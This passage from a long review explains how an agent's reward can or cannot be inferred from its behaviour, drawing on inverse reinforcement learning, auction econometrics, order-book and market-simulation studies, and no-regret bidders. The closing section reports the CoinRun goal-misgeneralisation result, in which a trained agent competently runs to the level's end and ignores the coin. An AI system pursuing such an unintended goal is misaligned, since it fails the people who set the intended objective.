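All three rows fit the observed choices exactly. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.2, meaning that the agent cares little about the future, must conclude that it leaves A so readily because it dislikes being there. Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that observers can infer it from choices if the agent's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

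### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings needs fewer assumptions about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from rescaling all rewards or adding a constant to them, and is harmless. Experimental ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal every preference, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it.

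In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, lies on some of these paths, so this behaviour fits y being worth either nothing or a little. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y is worth something and limits how much less than x it can be worth.

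Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere can recover the whole reward function to any precision. They assume that the agent acts optimally and that rewards depend only on the state. The procedure works like this:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best state is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
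2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the state is worth 1 − α.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

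Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real experimenter has this much control, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many different mazes and settings, inferring the rewards from a single maze each time. Even the best attempt was off by more than 5 on at least one square, which is half the value of the most valuable square.

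A softmax agent's reward can be identified from far fewer environments, because the frequency of each choice shows how strong a preference is. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The two must differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor, though not every such difference is enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition as a requirement that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient.

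The rerouted road meets the requirement. Both actions in A now lead back to A, so the future is the same either way and the agent's choice there depends only on the immediate rewards. The resident prefers staying by 1, so the reward for staying in A must be 1 higher than the reward for moving. On the old road, the resident preferred moving by 0.8 despite its lower immediate reward, so the future advantage of being in B rather than A must have been 1.8 after discounting, or 2 before it. The other rewards follow by the same arithmetic. The traveller prefers moving by 8 on the new road, so the observer can immediately tell the traveller from the resident.

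The second environment also lets an observer check the assumptions. The four rewards can be determined only up to a constant, which leaves three unknowns, and an observer who sees both environments has four preferences. Three of them determine the resident's rewards. These rewards imply that, with the road rerouted, the resident will prefer staying in B by 11, because moving to A now means being stuck there. If the observed preference is different, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

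But the check cannot detect an agent that acts purely out of habit. A reward of log π(a|s) explains its choices in every environment, because it makes all states equally valuable wherever the actions lead. Changing the environment separates present rewards from future ones only if the agent responds to the change. The method also assumes the agent understands the new environment and wants the same things in it.

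In practice, it matters how different the environments are. Suppose the second environment is the same as the first, except that one trip in a hundred from A ends up back in A. In theory this is enough to identify the reward, so the model is structurally identifiable. But the resident would then move 69.0% of the time and the traveller 69.2%, and an observer would need about 200,000 choices to tell them apart reliably, which makes the model practically non-identifiable. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that if the equations linking the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

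An observer can use a deadline instead of a second environment to identify the reward. In the last step before the deadline, the agent chooses on immediate reward alone. One step earlier, it also takes the last step into account. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from how the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, under certain conditions on how the agent can move between states. In the example with A and B, two steps are enough. The observer has to know what the agent receives at the deadline and assume that the other rewards stay the same over time.

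### Predictions that don't need the missing numbers

The ambiguity makes no difference for some purposes. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the environment where the observer watched a softmax agent, every reward that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. Potential shaping preserves this order because, by the cancellation described above, it changes every policy's lifetime reward by the same amount, −h(s₀). An assistant that takes over the agent's decisions in that environment can therefore use any reward that fits. If the agent is instead optimal, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others rank.

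The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is an example of this kind. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved the overall quality of routes by 16–24%. Roads mostly stay the same from day to day, so the missing numbers matter little.

An observer can also safely predict the effects of some changes. If a new toll applies to moving and nothing else changes, adding it to both the resident's and the traveller's rewards leaves them differing only by potential shaping. A toll of 9 would make both prefer to stay in A. To predict this, the observer must know how much the toll matters in units of reward.

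The data do not settle other questions, such as where each agent would choose to start. The resident would choose B, which is worth 20 to it against 18 for A, while the traveller would choose A, which is worth 18 to it against 10 for B. An assistant that knew only their behaviour could choose the best actions for either agent from either starting point, but it could not tell which of them would be better off starting in B.

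Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that certain predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. They also report that when data come from several environments and the tables of where actions lead are linearly independent, the inferred reward carries over to new environments even when it is not fully identified. An economist may therefore be able to answer a policy question without knowing people's exact preferences, as long as all the preferences that fit their behaviour give the same answer.

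### When the assumed planner is wrong

So far, the observer has had a correct model of how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate also study what happens when that model is wrong. The agent's real planner g turns its true reward R into a policy. The observer assumes a different planner f and finds a reward R′ that would produce the same policy, so that f(R′) = g(R). By one of their standards, the mistake is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R.

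They prove that the mistake is harmless by this standard only if the real planner behaves exactly as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by shifting reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. Of these changes, only scaling alters a softmax policy, so an observer who assumes softmax can safely be wrong only about the agent's sensitivity b.

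For instance, if the resident's sensitivity is really 2 and the observer assumes 1, every preference looks twice as strong as it is. The inferred rewards for staying are 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, but no rankings change. However, the observer would underestimate the effect of a toll. A toll of 9 would make the resident prefer to stay in A, while the observer would predict from the inferred rewards that it would still prefer to move.

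By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that even a slight error in the assumed discount factor, or in where actions lead, can cause very large errors in the reward. Suppose the observer in the example takes the discount factor to be 0.89 instead of 0.9 and settles on rewards of about 1 for staying in A, 890 for moving to B, −108 for staying in B and −1,000 for moving back. These rewards reproduce the resident's choices exactly with a discount factor of 0.89, but with the correct factor of 0.9, the best policy is to stay in A forever. The shaping terms no longer fully cancel, and they are so large that the remainder outweighs the resident's actual rewards.

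This is a worst case, since few observers would choose such extreme rewards. If the observer anchors the reward for moving at 0, the same error in the discount factor gives rewards of 0.99 and 2.01, which is close enough for most purposes. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the typical error is large. An observer with good reason to use an anchor, or to keep the rewards small, is much better protected from large errors than one who accepts any reward that fits.

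Skalse and Abate prove that if the data do not allow an observer with the correct planner to determine the ranking of policies, no observer with an incorrect planner can be sure of getting it right.

### People who change their minds

Most of these models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as they get closer.

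Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits, which come one step later, are worth 30. Going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has joined and it is time to exercise, the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

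Even if the observer knows that the person is naïve and knows the discount function, the choices leave the reward open. Compare two people:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes joining things | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For both of them, buying the membership looks better than going home by exactly 1, and later, going home looks better than exercising by exactly 1, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities. But if they discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.9, the person who wants to be fit would join and exercise, and the one who likes joining things would still go home. An assistant correcting for the person's impatience could not determine from these choices whether to send them to the gym.

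Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation in nearly every environment where all episodes eventually end. If the person's discount function and the one the assistant wants to use give different relative weights to the next step, then for any true reward there is another that fits the same behaviour but leads to different choices under the assistant's discounting. Knowing the planner, including its biases, is therefore not enough to work out what the person would do without them. The observer needs evidence from outside these choices. Here, the observer could get it by offering the benefits without the exercise, because only the person who wants to be fit will care whether they get them.

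## Whether market rules hide incentives or reveal them

Platt and Gebbie could not link most of their traders' parameters to prices, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can fit any behaviour. These two failures happen at different points between what a trader wants and what an observer sees, and they have different remedies, so the first result is not a practical demonstration of the second.

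### Three places to lose information

Information about a trader's incentives can be lost at each of three steps. The trader's planner turns a reward function into a policy, the market turns the orders of many traders into a price, and the observer makes an estimate from a limited record of prices.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only the first step. They gave the observer the agent's complete policy, so the observer did not have to infer it from market outcomes or limited data. Potential shaping also causes a loss at this step, but a smaller one because the observer knows the planner.

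A small order book shows the second loss. Suppose three buyers bid 105, 103 and 99 for one share each, and three sellers ask 98, 102 and 104. The Jacob Leal model's matching routine pairs 105 with 98 and 103 with 102, then stops because 99 is below 104. The last trade sets the price at 102.5, halfway between 103 and 102. The price would be the same if the first buyer had bid 110, or if the third had bid anything up to 103. An observer could distinguish these order books by seeing the orders, but not from the price alone.

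Platt and Gebbie's calibrations don't separate this loss from the third, which comes from finite data and a noisy estimate. Wang and colleagues' results with traded volume show that at least part of the failure came from looking only at prices.

Neither of the 2016 studies could have shown a loss at the first step, because neither had a payoff among its free parameters. Other market models do have this loss. In the model that Kukacka and Barunik estimated, the traders' response to profit and their aversion to risk affect prices only through the ratio between them. Even a full record of which forecasting rule each trader used would not separate the two.

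So a perfect calibration would let the observer recover only the traders' policies. Recovering their incentives would still require an assumption about the planner and a way to determine the missing numbers in the reward.

### A trading rule that economists can invert

Platt and Gebbie conjectured that order matching itself makes parameters hard to recover. If realistic trading rules generally had this effect, parameters should also be hard to recover in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid.

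Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed that an economist who sees the bids and knows the number of bidders can recover the distribution of the bidders' values (what the object is worth to each of them) without assuming the distribution's shape. The result requires that values are independent, that bidders care only about their expected profit, and that each bids as well as possible given how the others bid.

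The recovery works by reversing the bidder's calculation. A bidder with value v who bids b gains v − b if she wins. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids less than b, and g(b) the corresponding density. Raising the bid slightly makes winning more likely but also more expensive. At the best bid these effects balance, which gives

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)·g(b)),

where N is the number of bidders. The economist can estimate everything on the right from the bids. Suppose there are two bidders and bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5. A bid of 0.3 beats the rival 60% of the time, so G is 0.6 and g is 2, and the bidder's value must be 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6. The same calculation for other bids shows that everyone bids half their value and that values are uniform between 0 and 1.

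Like the anchor action in the previous section, the auction's rules make part of the reward known. A loser gets nothing and a winner pays her bid, so only v is unknown.

The economist can recover the distribution of bids even if the seller publishes only the winning bid, provided the bids are independent and come from the same distribution. With two bidders, the winning bid is below 0.25 only if both bids are. If this happens in a quarter of auctions, each bidder must bid below 0.25 half the time. Repeating the calculation at every bid level gives the whole distribution.

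A realistic rule that turns many bids into one price therefore does not necessarily hide what the bidders want. The conjecture could still be right about order books, where the price depends on a long history of earlier orders and the observer sees one history instead of many separate auctions.

### Orders in a real order book

Economists have applied similar reasoning to order books, using the orders as data instead of the price. In *Empirical Analysis of Limit Order Markets*, Hollifield, Miller and Sandås (2004) modelled a trader who weighs an order's price against its chance of execution and the risk of being "picked off", which happens when the share's value changes and someone trades against the order before the trader can cancel it.

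Suppose a buyer can pay 101 for a share now, or offer 100 and have a 60% chance of a trade. If the buyer values the share at v, and we ignore the risk of being picked off, the first option is worth v − 101 and the second 0.6(v − 100). The first is worth more when v is above 102.5, so a buyer who pays 101 values the share at more than that, and one who waits values it at less. Each choice identifies a range for the trader's value, and the ranges are narrower when there are more orders to choose from. *Estimating the Gains From Trade in Limit Order Markets* uses this approach to estimate the distribution of traders' values from records of orders, executions and cancellations.

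This is good evidence that order matching doesn't prevent the recovery of incentives when the observer has the orders. But the estimates are only as accurate as the model of the trader. Hollifield and colleagues could not observe traders' true values, so they tested one of the model's implications, that the best order moves steadily in one direction as a trader's value rises. In data from the Stockholm Stock Exchange, they did not reject this implication for buy orders or sell orders separately, but they rejected it for the two together.

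### Different bidders, identical bids

The 2000 auction result assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. A risk-averse bidder bids more, accepting a smaller gain for a better chance of winning. A common model sets the utility of a gain x to x^θ, where θ is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and smaller for a more risk-averse one. If N bidders have values distributed uniformly between 0 and some maximum, each bids the fraction (N − 1)/(N − 1 + θ) of their value.

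| | Risk-neutral bidders | Risk-averse bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a gain x | x | x^0.5 |
| Values | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Uniform on 0 to 0.75 |
| Fraction of value bid, two bidders | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Highest possible bid, two bidders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of value bid, three bidders | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Highest possible bid, three bidders | 0.667 | 0.6 |

With two bidders, both groups' bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. However many auctions the economist observes, they can't tell whether the bidders value the object highly or are just anxious to win it. Any θ between 0 and 1 fits the bids if the highest value is (1 + θ)/2.

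The bids still limit what a bidder's value can be. Nobody in the model bids more than the object is worth to them, and a risk-averse bidder's value is never higher than the risk-neutral formula implies. Someone who bids 0.3 must therefore have a value between 0.3 and 0.6, so the value is partially identified.

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First‐Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, proved that bids do not in general identify the model with risk-averse bidders. Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2002), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, found that this is true even when utility is restricted to a standard family. A model in which bidders have constant relative risk aversion, the family in the table, can fit any distribution of bids. So can a model with constant absolute risk aversion,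 in which a bidder's attitude to a gamble over a fixed sum doesn't change with wealth. Bids alone are therefore not enough to tell which family is right, a problem similar to that of inferring a reward from a policy alone.

A third bidder separates the two groups. If R is the highest bid with three bidders divided by the highest bid with two, the formula for bids gives

θ = 2(R − 1)/(2 − R).

R is 1.333 for the risk-neutral group, which gives θ = 1, and 1.2 for the risk-averse group, which gives θ = 0.5. The extra bidder acts as a second environment. Guerre and colleagues proved in 2009 that this approach works without assuming a formula for utility if the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to their values. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction because it excludes the number of bidders from the things that affect values. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026)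 still cites the 2009 paper for identifying risk aversion under such restrictions.

The restriction can easily fail outside a laboratory, because better objects attract more bidders. Suppose the bidders are the risk-averse group, but the objects that attract a third bidder are worth 11% more, so values for those objects run up to 0.833. The highest bid with three bidders is then 0.8 × 0.833 = 0.667. The economist would conclude that the bidders are risk-neutral, although θ is 0.5.

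Bidders may also know things about an object that the economist doesn't, such as the quality of a stand of timber. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) warns that ignoring this hidden information can bias estimates of risk aversion. It accounts for the problem by using several bids from each auction and changes in the number of bidders. Comparing bids within an auction helps because hidden quality affects all of them.

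Campo and colleagues instead assumed a formula for utility and a formula for how one point in the distribution of values, such as the highest value, depends on the object's observable characteristics. Together these assumptions identify risk aversion, but neither is enough alone. When they applied the method to US Forest Service timber sales, they found that bidders were fairly risk-averse.

Even then, the estimate improves slowly as data accumulate, so it may still be too imprecise to be useful in practice. With an ordinary estimator, four times as much data halves the error. Under the weakest smoothness condition that Campo and colleagues consider, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, even at the best possible rate.

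### Checking the estimates against assigned values

Nobody knows what a stand of timber is worth to each bidder, but experimenters can assign values. Bajari and Hortacsu's *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (2003) used an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin in which 18 business students bid for objects whose value to each student was a random amount between $0 and $30. A winner received that amount minus the bid. For each value, students wrote down one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six, so the exclusion restriction held by design.

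Bajari and Hortacsu first estimated the values from the bids as if the students were risk-neutral and alike. With six bidders, they could not reject the hypothesis that the estimated and true distributions were the same. With three bidders, many estimates fell between $30 and $40, although no true value was above $30.

The students' bids explain the difference. With three bidders, the risk-neutral formula predicts a bid of 67% of the value, but regressions of the students' bids imply that they bid about 81%. The estimator multiplies a uniformly distributed bid by 1.5, so it estimates a $30 value at more than $36. With six bidders, students bid about 87% against a prediction of 83%, and the same error adds only about a dollar. Stronger competition narrows the gap between value and bid, so a wrong assumption about risk matters less.

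Risk aversion might explain the high bids. To test this, Bajari and Hortacsu used the true values to estimate each student's coefficient of relative risk aversion, 1 − θ. The average was about 0.53 in auctions with three bidders and 0.22 in auctions with six, and the six-bidder estimate was lower for 16 of the 18 students. If the model were right, the two estimates would agree. The experiment met the exclusion restriction, but the assumed formula for utility did not fit the bids.

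The results were worse when Bajari and Hortacsu estimated risk aversion from bids alone. In two of the three sessions, every coefficient was significantly above 1. In this model, that would mean students bid more than they valued the objects, but no student did. Adding or removing data points also changed the estimates. Bajari and Hortacsu eventually set the coefficient at 0.5 for everyone, and the estimated values were then reasonably close to the true ones.

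In their 2003 draft, Bajari and Hortaçsu favoured a different model, in which bidders are risk-neutral but draw their values from different distributions. In the journal version (2005), they report that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates of values. The experiment therefore supports the recovery of values much better than the recovery of attitudes to risk. It may also be a hard test, because the stakes were small. With three bidders, departing from the risk-neutral bid lost a student an average of only $0.36 per auction in expected earnings.

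### A taste for safety or a mistake about the odds

A bidder may also bid high because they want to maximise expected profit but underestimate the chance of winning. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) point out in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions* that one form of this error is observationally equivalent to constant relative risk aversion.

Let p be the true probability of winning with a bid of b. The risk-averse bidder in the table maximises

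√(v − b) · p.

A risk-neutral bidder who treats the probability p as if it were p², so that a 50% chance feels like 25%, maximises

(v − b) · p².

The second expression is the square of the first, so the same bid maximises both. Adding a third bidder changes p but not this relationship. The comparison that separated the two groups in the table therefore can't distinguish a preference from a mistake.

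The ambiguity matters to anyone bidding on the person's behalf. With one rival whose bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5, an assistant should bid two thirds of the value for the risk-averse person, but half for the person who misjudges the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here even though everyone knows the market's rules. The auction fixes the monetary payoffs and the chance of winning with each bid, but not how the bidder perceives that chance.

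Haruvy and colleagues separated risk aversion from a tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Their 208 subjects bid against a computer that drew its bid at random between 100 and a ceiling. The subjects' own values went up to 500. A risk-neutral bidder never bids above 300, so lowering the ceiling from 500 or 400 to 300 should not change their bid. A risk-averse bidder with a high value bids more than 300 under the higher ceiling but exactly 300 under the lower one, because that bid is certain to win. For some values, a bidder who misjudges probabilities in this way bids less under the higher ceiling.

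Each subject made six pairs of bids. With two exceptions allowed per person, 43 subjects fitted risk aversion and 65 fitted the error about probabilities, including 21 who fitted both. Another 19 didn't change their bids, and the remaining 102 fitted neither theory. The most common pattern among pairs with high values was to bid above 300 under the higher ceiling and below 300 under the lower one, perhaps because the ceiling itself influenced what people considered a reasonable bid.

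The experiment shows that a well-chosen change in the rules can separate a preference from a particular bias. It would not separate risk aversion from the error of squaring probabilities, because a risk-averse bidder and a bidder who makes that error would bid the same under every ceiling.

Random mistakes cause a related problem. Bajari and Hortacsu also fitted a model in which bidders make such mistakes because they choose bids by a softmax rule. If the number of bidders never changes, these bidders can't be distinguished from bidders who make no mistakes but have different values. Varying the number of bidders and adding an assumption about the shape of the distribution of values solved this in theory, but the softmax model still recovered the true values worst of the four models they tried.

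### Inferring rewards from trading records

In auction studies, the rules largely determine the form of the reward that researchers start with. Those who apply inverse reinforcement learning to markets usually try to learn more of the reward from the data.

In *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues (2017) used a month of trades and best quotes for 42 shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. They grouped periods of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes into market states with similar changes in price, spread, volume and the balance of waiting orders. They then inferred how rewarding each state was for a typical trader at each time scale.

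The records did not show who placed which order, so Hendricks and colleagues counted a period of rising prices as a decision to buy and a period of falling prices as a decision to sell. But every trade has a buyer and a seller, and a price can rise because sellers withdraw. The price changes also helped define the states, meaning the situations in which traders acted, so the states and the supposed actions came partly from the same numbers.

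The inferred rewards were low in states with a small spread, perhaps because these offer traders fewer chances to profit. The rewards also differed between time scales, which might mean that fast and slow traders want different things. Hendricks and colleagues had no known objectives to compare with these results, and they acknowledge that explaining them is "difficult without knowledge of the ground truth". All three losses of information occur here, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

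A simulated trader is a better test because its reward is known. Roa-Vicens and colleagues tested three inference methods on between 512 and 16,384 examples of a simulated expert trader's behaviour. All three worked adequately when the reward counted filled orders, but only the two that allowed nonlinear reward functions did well on the risk-averse reward.

However, they judged success by how much of the true reward a trader would lose by following the inferred one. They did not compare the reward functions directly, because different functions could have produced the same behaviour. If the expert chose by softmax, a reward built from the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities would also score perfectly by this measure. The test therefore shows that the methods found a reward that leads to good trading in the same market, but not that they found the expert's own reward.

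A later study used a more realistic market and changed it between training and testing. Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, trained a neural network to imitate 60 days of the order book for Tencent shares in Hong Kong. They then trained three trading programs in this artificial market and tried to infer their rewards with the method of Fu and colleagues, which aims to find rewards that remain valid when the environment changes. For comparison, they also trained a method that only imitates behaviour, and tested both methods on data from the following month.

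| Trading program | Average reward earned by the program | Share earned using the inferred reward | Share earned by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,047 | 48% | 31% |
| Second | 4,177 | 51% | 38% |
| Third | 1,483 | 85% | 69% |

Learning a reward worked better than imitation in all three cases, which suggests that the inferred rewards captured something useful about the programs' aims. But about half the reward was missing for the two best programs. The researchers had the true reward functions but did not compare the inferred ones with them. Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here, because outcomes in this market are random and the reward depends on the action.

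### Household objectives in simulated economies

Economists who simulate whole economies face the same choice between copying behaviour and inferring the incentives behind it. *Economic World Model* (2026) copies behaviour. It fits household decisions to the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2014–2024 and checks them against the actions of individual households and the distribution of actions within groups. It also uses the model to study government borrowing. The survey provides real choices to check against, but households might choose differently under a policy that was not in place during those years.

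Lickel's *Enhancing macroeconomic Agent-Based Models (ABMs) with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the second route. Simulated households increasingly learn how to respond to a crisis, but modellers still write the households' rewards by hand, for instance by choosing how heavily to penalise a loan default. Lickel plans to infer the reward from a survey of household finances in the euro area, again with Fu and colleagues' method. The simulated households would keep this reward while the modeller changed the policy or the economic shock, so any difference in the outcome would come from that change and not from new preferences.

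This is a research plan and has no results yet. The survey records what households own, owe and earn, but not their true reward function, so a successful fit would not show that the inferred reward is the right one to hold fixed. Researchers could check the method by testing whether it recovers known rewards from simulated households. They could also check its predictions against a past change in lending rules, though different rewards might still predict the same response.

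Lickel acknowledges that the reward is underdetermined and that equally plausible rewards can rank policies differently, but also wants to make the assumed objective explicit enough for others to audit. A modeller could build on this by running each policy with several rewards that fit the survey equally well. This would show whether, for example, direct payments protect households better than a pause on loan repayments under every one of those rewards.

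## Whether the problem arises for agents that learn

Developers who train a trading program or a game-playing network know its reward function because they wrote it, whereas Lickel cannot look up the reward function of a household in the euro area. Developers can also copy the trained agent and run it in any number of test environments. If incentives were hard to infer only because people are complicated and hard to experiment on, most of the difficulty should disappear for trained agents.

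Whether the identification problem arises for agents that learn depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose developers train a program to maximise profit while prices are rising, and it learns to buy. The reward used in training was profit, but the trained agent's objective is buying, so it will keep buying when prices fall. As long as prices rise, a reward function for either profit or buying predicts its trades, so an observer who only needs forecasts for that market can use either.

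### Bidders who learn

The auction studies in the previous section mostly assumed that bidders already bid as well as possible given how the others bid. That is implausible for advertising next to search results, where every search triggers a new auction and the competition changes constantly. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks them by their bids, weighted by a score. When someone clicks an ad, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Many large advertisers leave the bidding to software that learns as it bids.

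Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced the assumption of optimal bidding with a weaker one, that the bidder has little regret. Over the whole period, the bidder's average payoff must be at most ε below what the best single fixed bid would have earned. If v is the bidder's value for a click, this means that for every alternative bid b′,

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

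where ΔP and ΔC are the changes in clicks and in cost if the advertiser had bid b′ throughout. Researchers can calculate both from the auction records, which leaves only v and ε unknown. They don't need to know which learning algorithm the bidder uses or what it believes about its rivals.

Suppose an advertiser's bids brought in 10 clicks for £10. A lower fixed bid would have brought 6 clicks for £3, and a higher one 12 clicks for £16. If the advertiser has no regret, the four clicks it would have lost by bidding lower are worth at least the £7 it would have saved, or £1.75 each. The two clicks it would have gained by bidding higher are worth at most the extra £6 they would have cost, or £3 each. So the value of a click, v, lies between £1.75 and £3. Allowing a regret, ε, of £1 widens the range to between £1.50 and £3.50. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of v and ε that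 fit the bids the rationalizable set. This is an example of partial identification.

Some bids are inconsistent with every value of v unless the bidder has some regret. If the higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for £15, v would have to be at least £1.75 and at most £1.25. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is £1, which gives v = £1.50. When Nekipelov and colleagues needed a single estimate, they also chose the value with the least regret, but they measured regret as a proportion of the payoff.

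They applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts in one industry, all of which changed their bids frequently. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value. In a typical account, about 30% of the ads had almost no regret or negative regret, which is possible because a bidder who adapts can beat every fixed bid. For the other ads, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the payoff, which suggests that the software was still learning.

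The true values were unknown, so these estimates could not be checked. They are also least reliable for ads whose bidders were still learning. In the last example, the advertiser's value could be £2 if its regret was £3, and choosing the value with the least regret assumes that the advertiser learned as well as its bids allow. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), which applied the method to six more advertising markets, notes that the shape of the set generally depends on the parameters of the learning algorithm.

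According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Nisan and Noti later obtained a single value by assuming that values with less regret are more likely, and their predictions beat those of classical models on several data sets from experiments with people. Noti and Syrgkanis found that a method of this kind was better than standard econometric methods at predicting behaviour under changed conditions, such as a different supply of advertising space.

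Learning therefore does not in itself prevent researchers from identifying a bidder's incentives. As in the first-price auctions, v is the only unknown once researchers know the rules and assume that the bidder is trying to make money.

### Learning traders in simulated markets

In a simulated market, the modeller sets the learners' rewards, so it would be easy to test whether those rewards can be recovered from the learners' behaviour. The main studies of learning traders had other aims.

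*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework in which agents learn in a simulation while an outer program adjusts the simulation's parameters. One example uses a laboratory experiment in which people acted as producers and forecast the price of a good. Each simulated producer earns 1,300 points minus 260 times the square of its forecasting error. It also incurs a penalty, λ, for each unit of information it processes. The producer is fully rational when λ is zero and guesses at random when λ is very large.

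The outer program searched for the mean and spread of λ that best reproduced the prices in the experiment. The average error was 0.005, compared with 0.010 for the theoretical equilibrium and 0.013 for fully rational learners. But this calibration takes the reward as given and estimates part of the planner. Doubling both the points and λ would leave every producer's best policy unchanged, so the estimate of λ depends on the assumption that people cared about the points exactly as in the formula. Evans and colleagues report how well the prices fit, but not whether their method recovers a known λ from simulated prices.

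After the calibrations with Platt, Gebbie added learners to a market model. In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks and Gebbie (2022) gave a single learner a large block of shares to sell within a simulated day. At each of up to 430 decision points, it could sell anything from nothing to twice the scheduled amount, and its reward was the money it received. Dicks and Gebbie calibrated six parameters of the other traders to a day of real prices, and acknowledged that different parameter sets could produce similar results. They set the learner's reward and learning rate by hand, so they did not try to recover either.

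A learner's behaviour can be misleading about its reward. In Dicks and Gebbie's simulations, some learners distinguished five levels each of time, inventory, spread and volume, and others distinguished ten. All had the same reward and trained for 1,000 simulated days. The learners with ten levels ended up selling more when the spread was wide and few buyers were waiting, which is the opposite of what a seller should do. Dicks and Gebbie suggest that these learners had not trained long enough to visit the rarer states often. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that their reward favoured selling at wide spreads.

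An observer with only market data would have even less evidence about the learner's reward. Adding the learner had little effect on most of the statistics used for calibration. The exception was the Hurst exponent, which fell further when the learner had more shares to sell, but this reflects the size of the order rather than the reward. Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie (2023) found in *Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model* that adding many learners brought the simulation closer to real data, though it still lacked the data's full complexity. This comparison, too, tests the simulation's realism rather than whether an observer could infer the learners' rewards.

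### The coin at the end of the level

All these studies assume that an agent trained on a reward learns to pursue it, well or badly. A well-known video game experiment showed that the agent may instead learn to pursue something else competently.

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on many different levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have acted identically to one whose goal was to go right, and earned the same reward.

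They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

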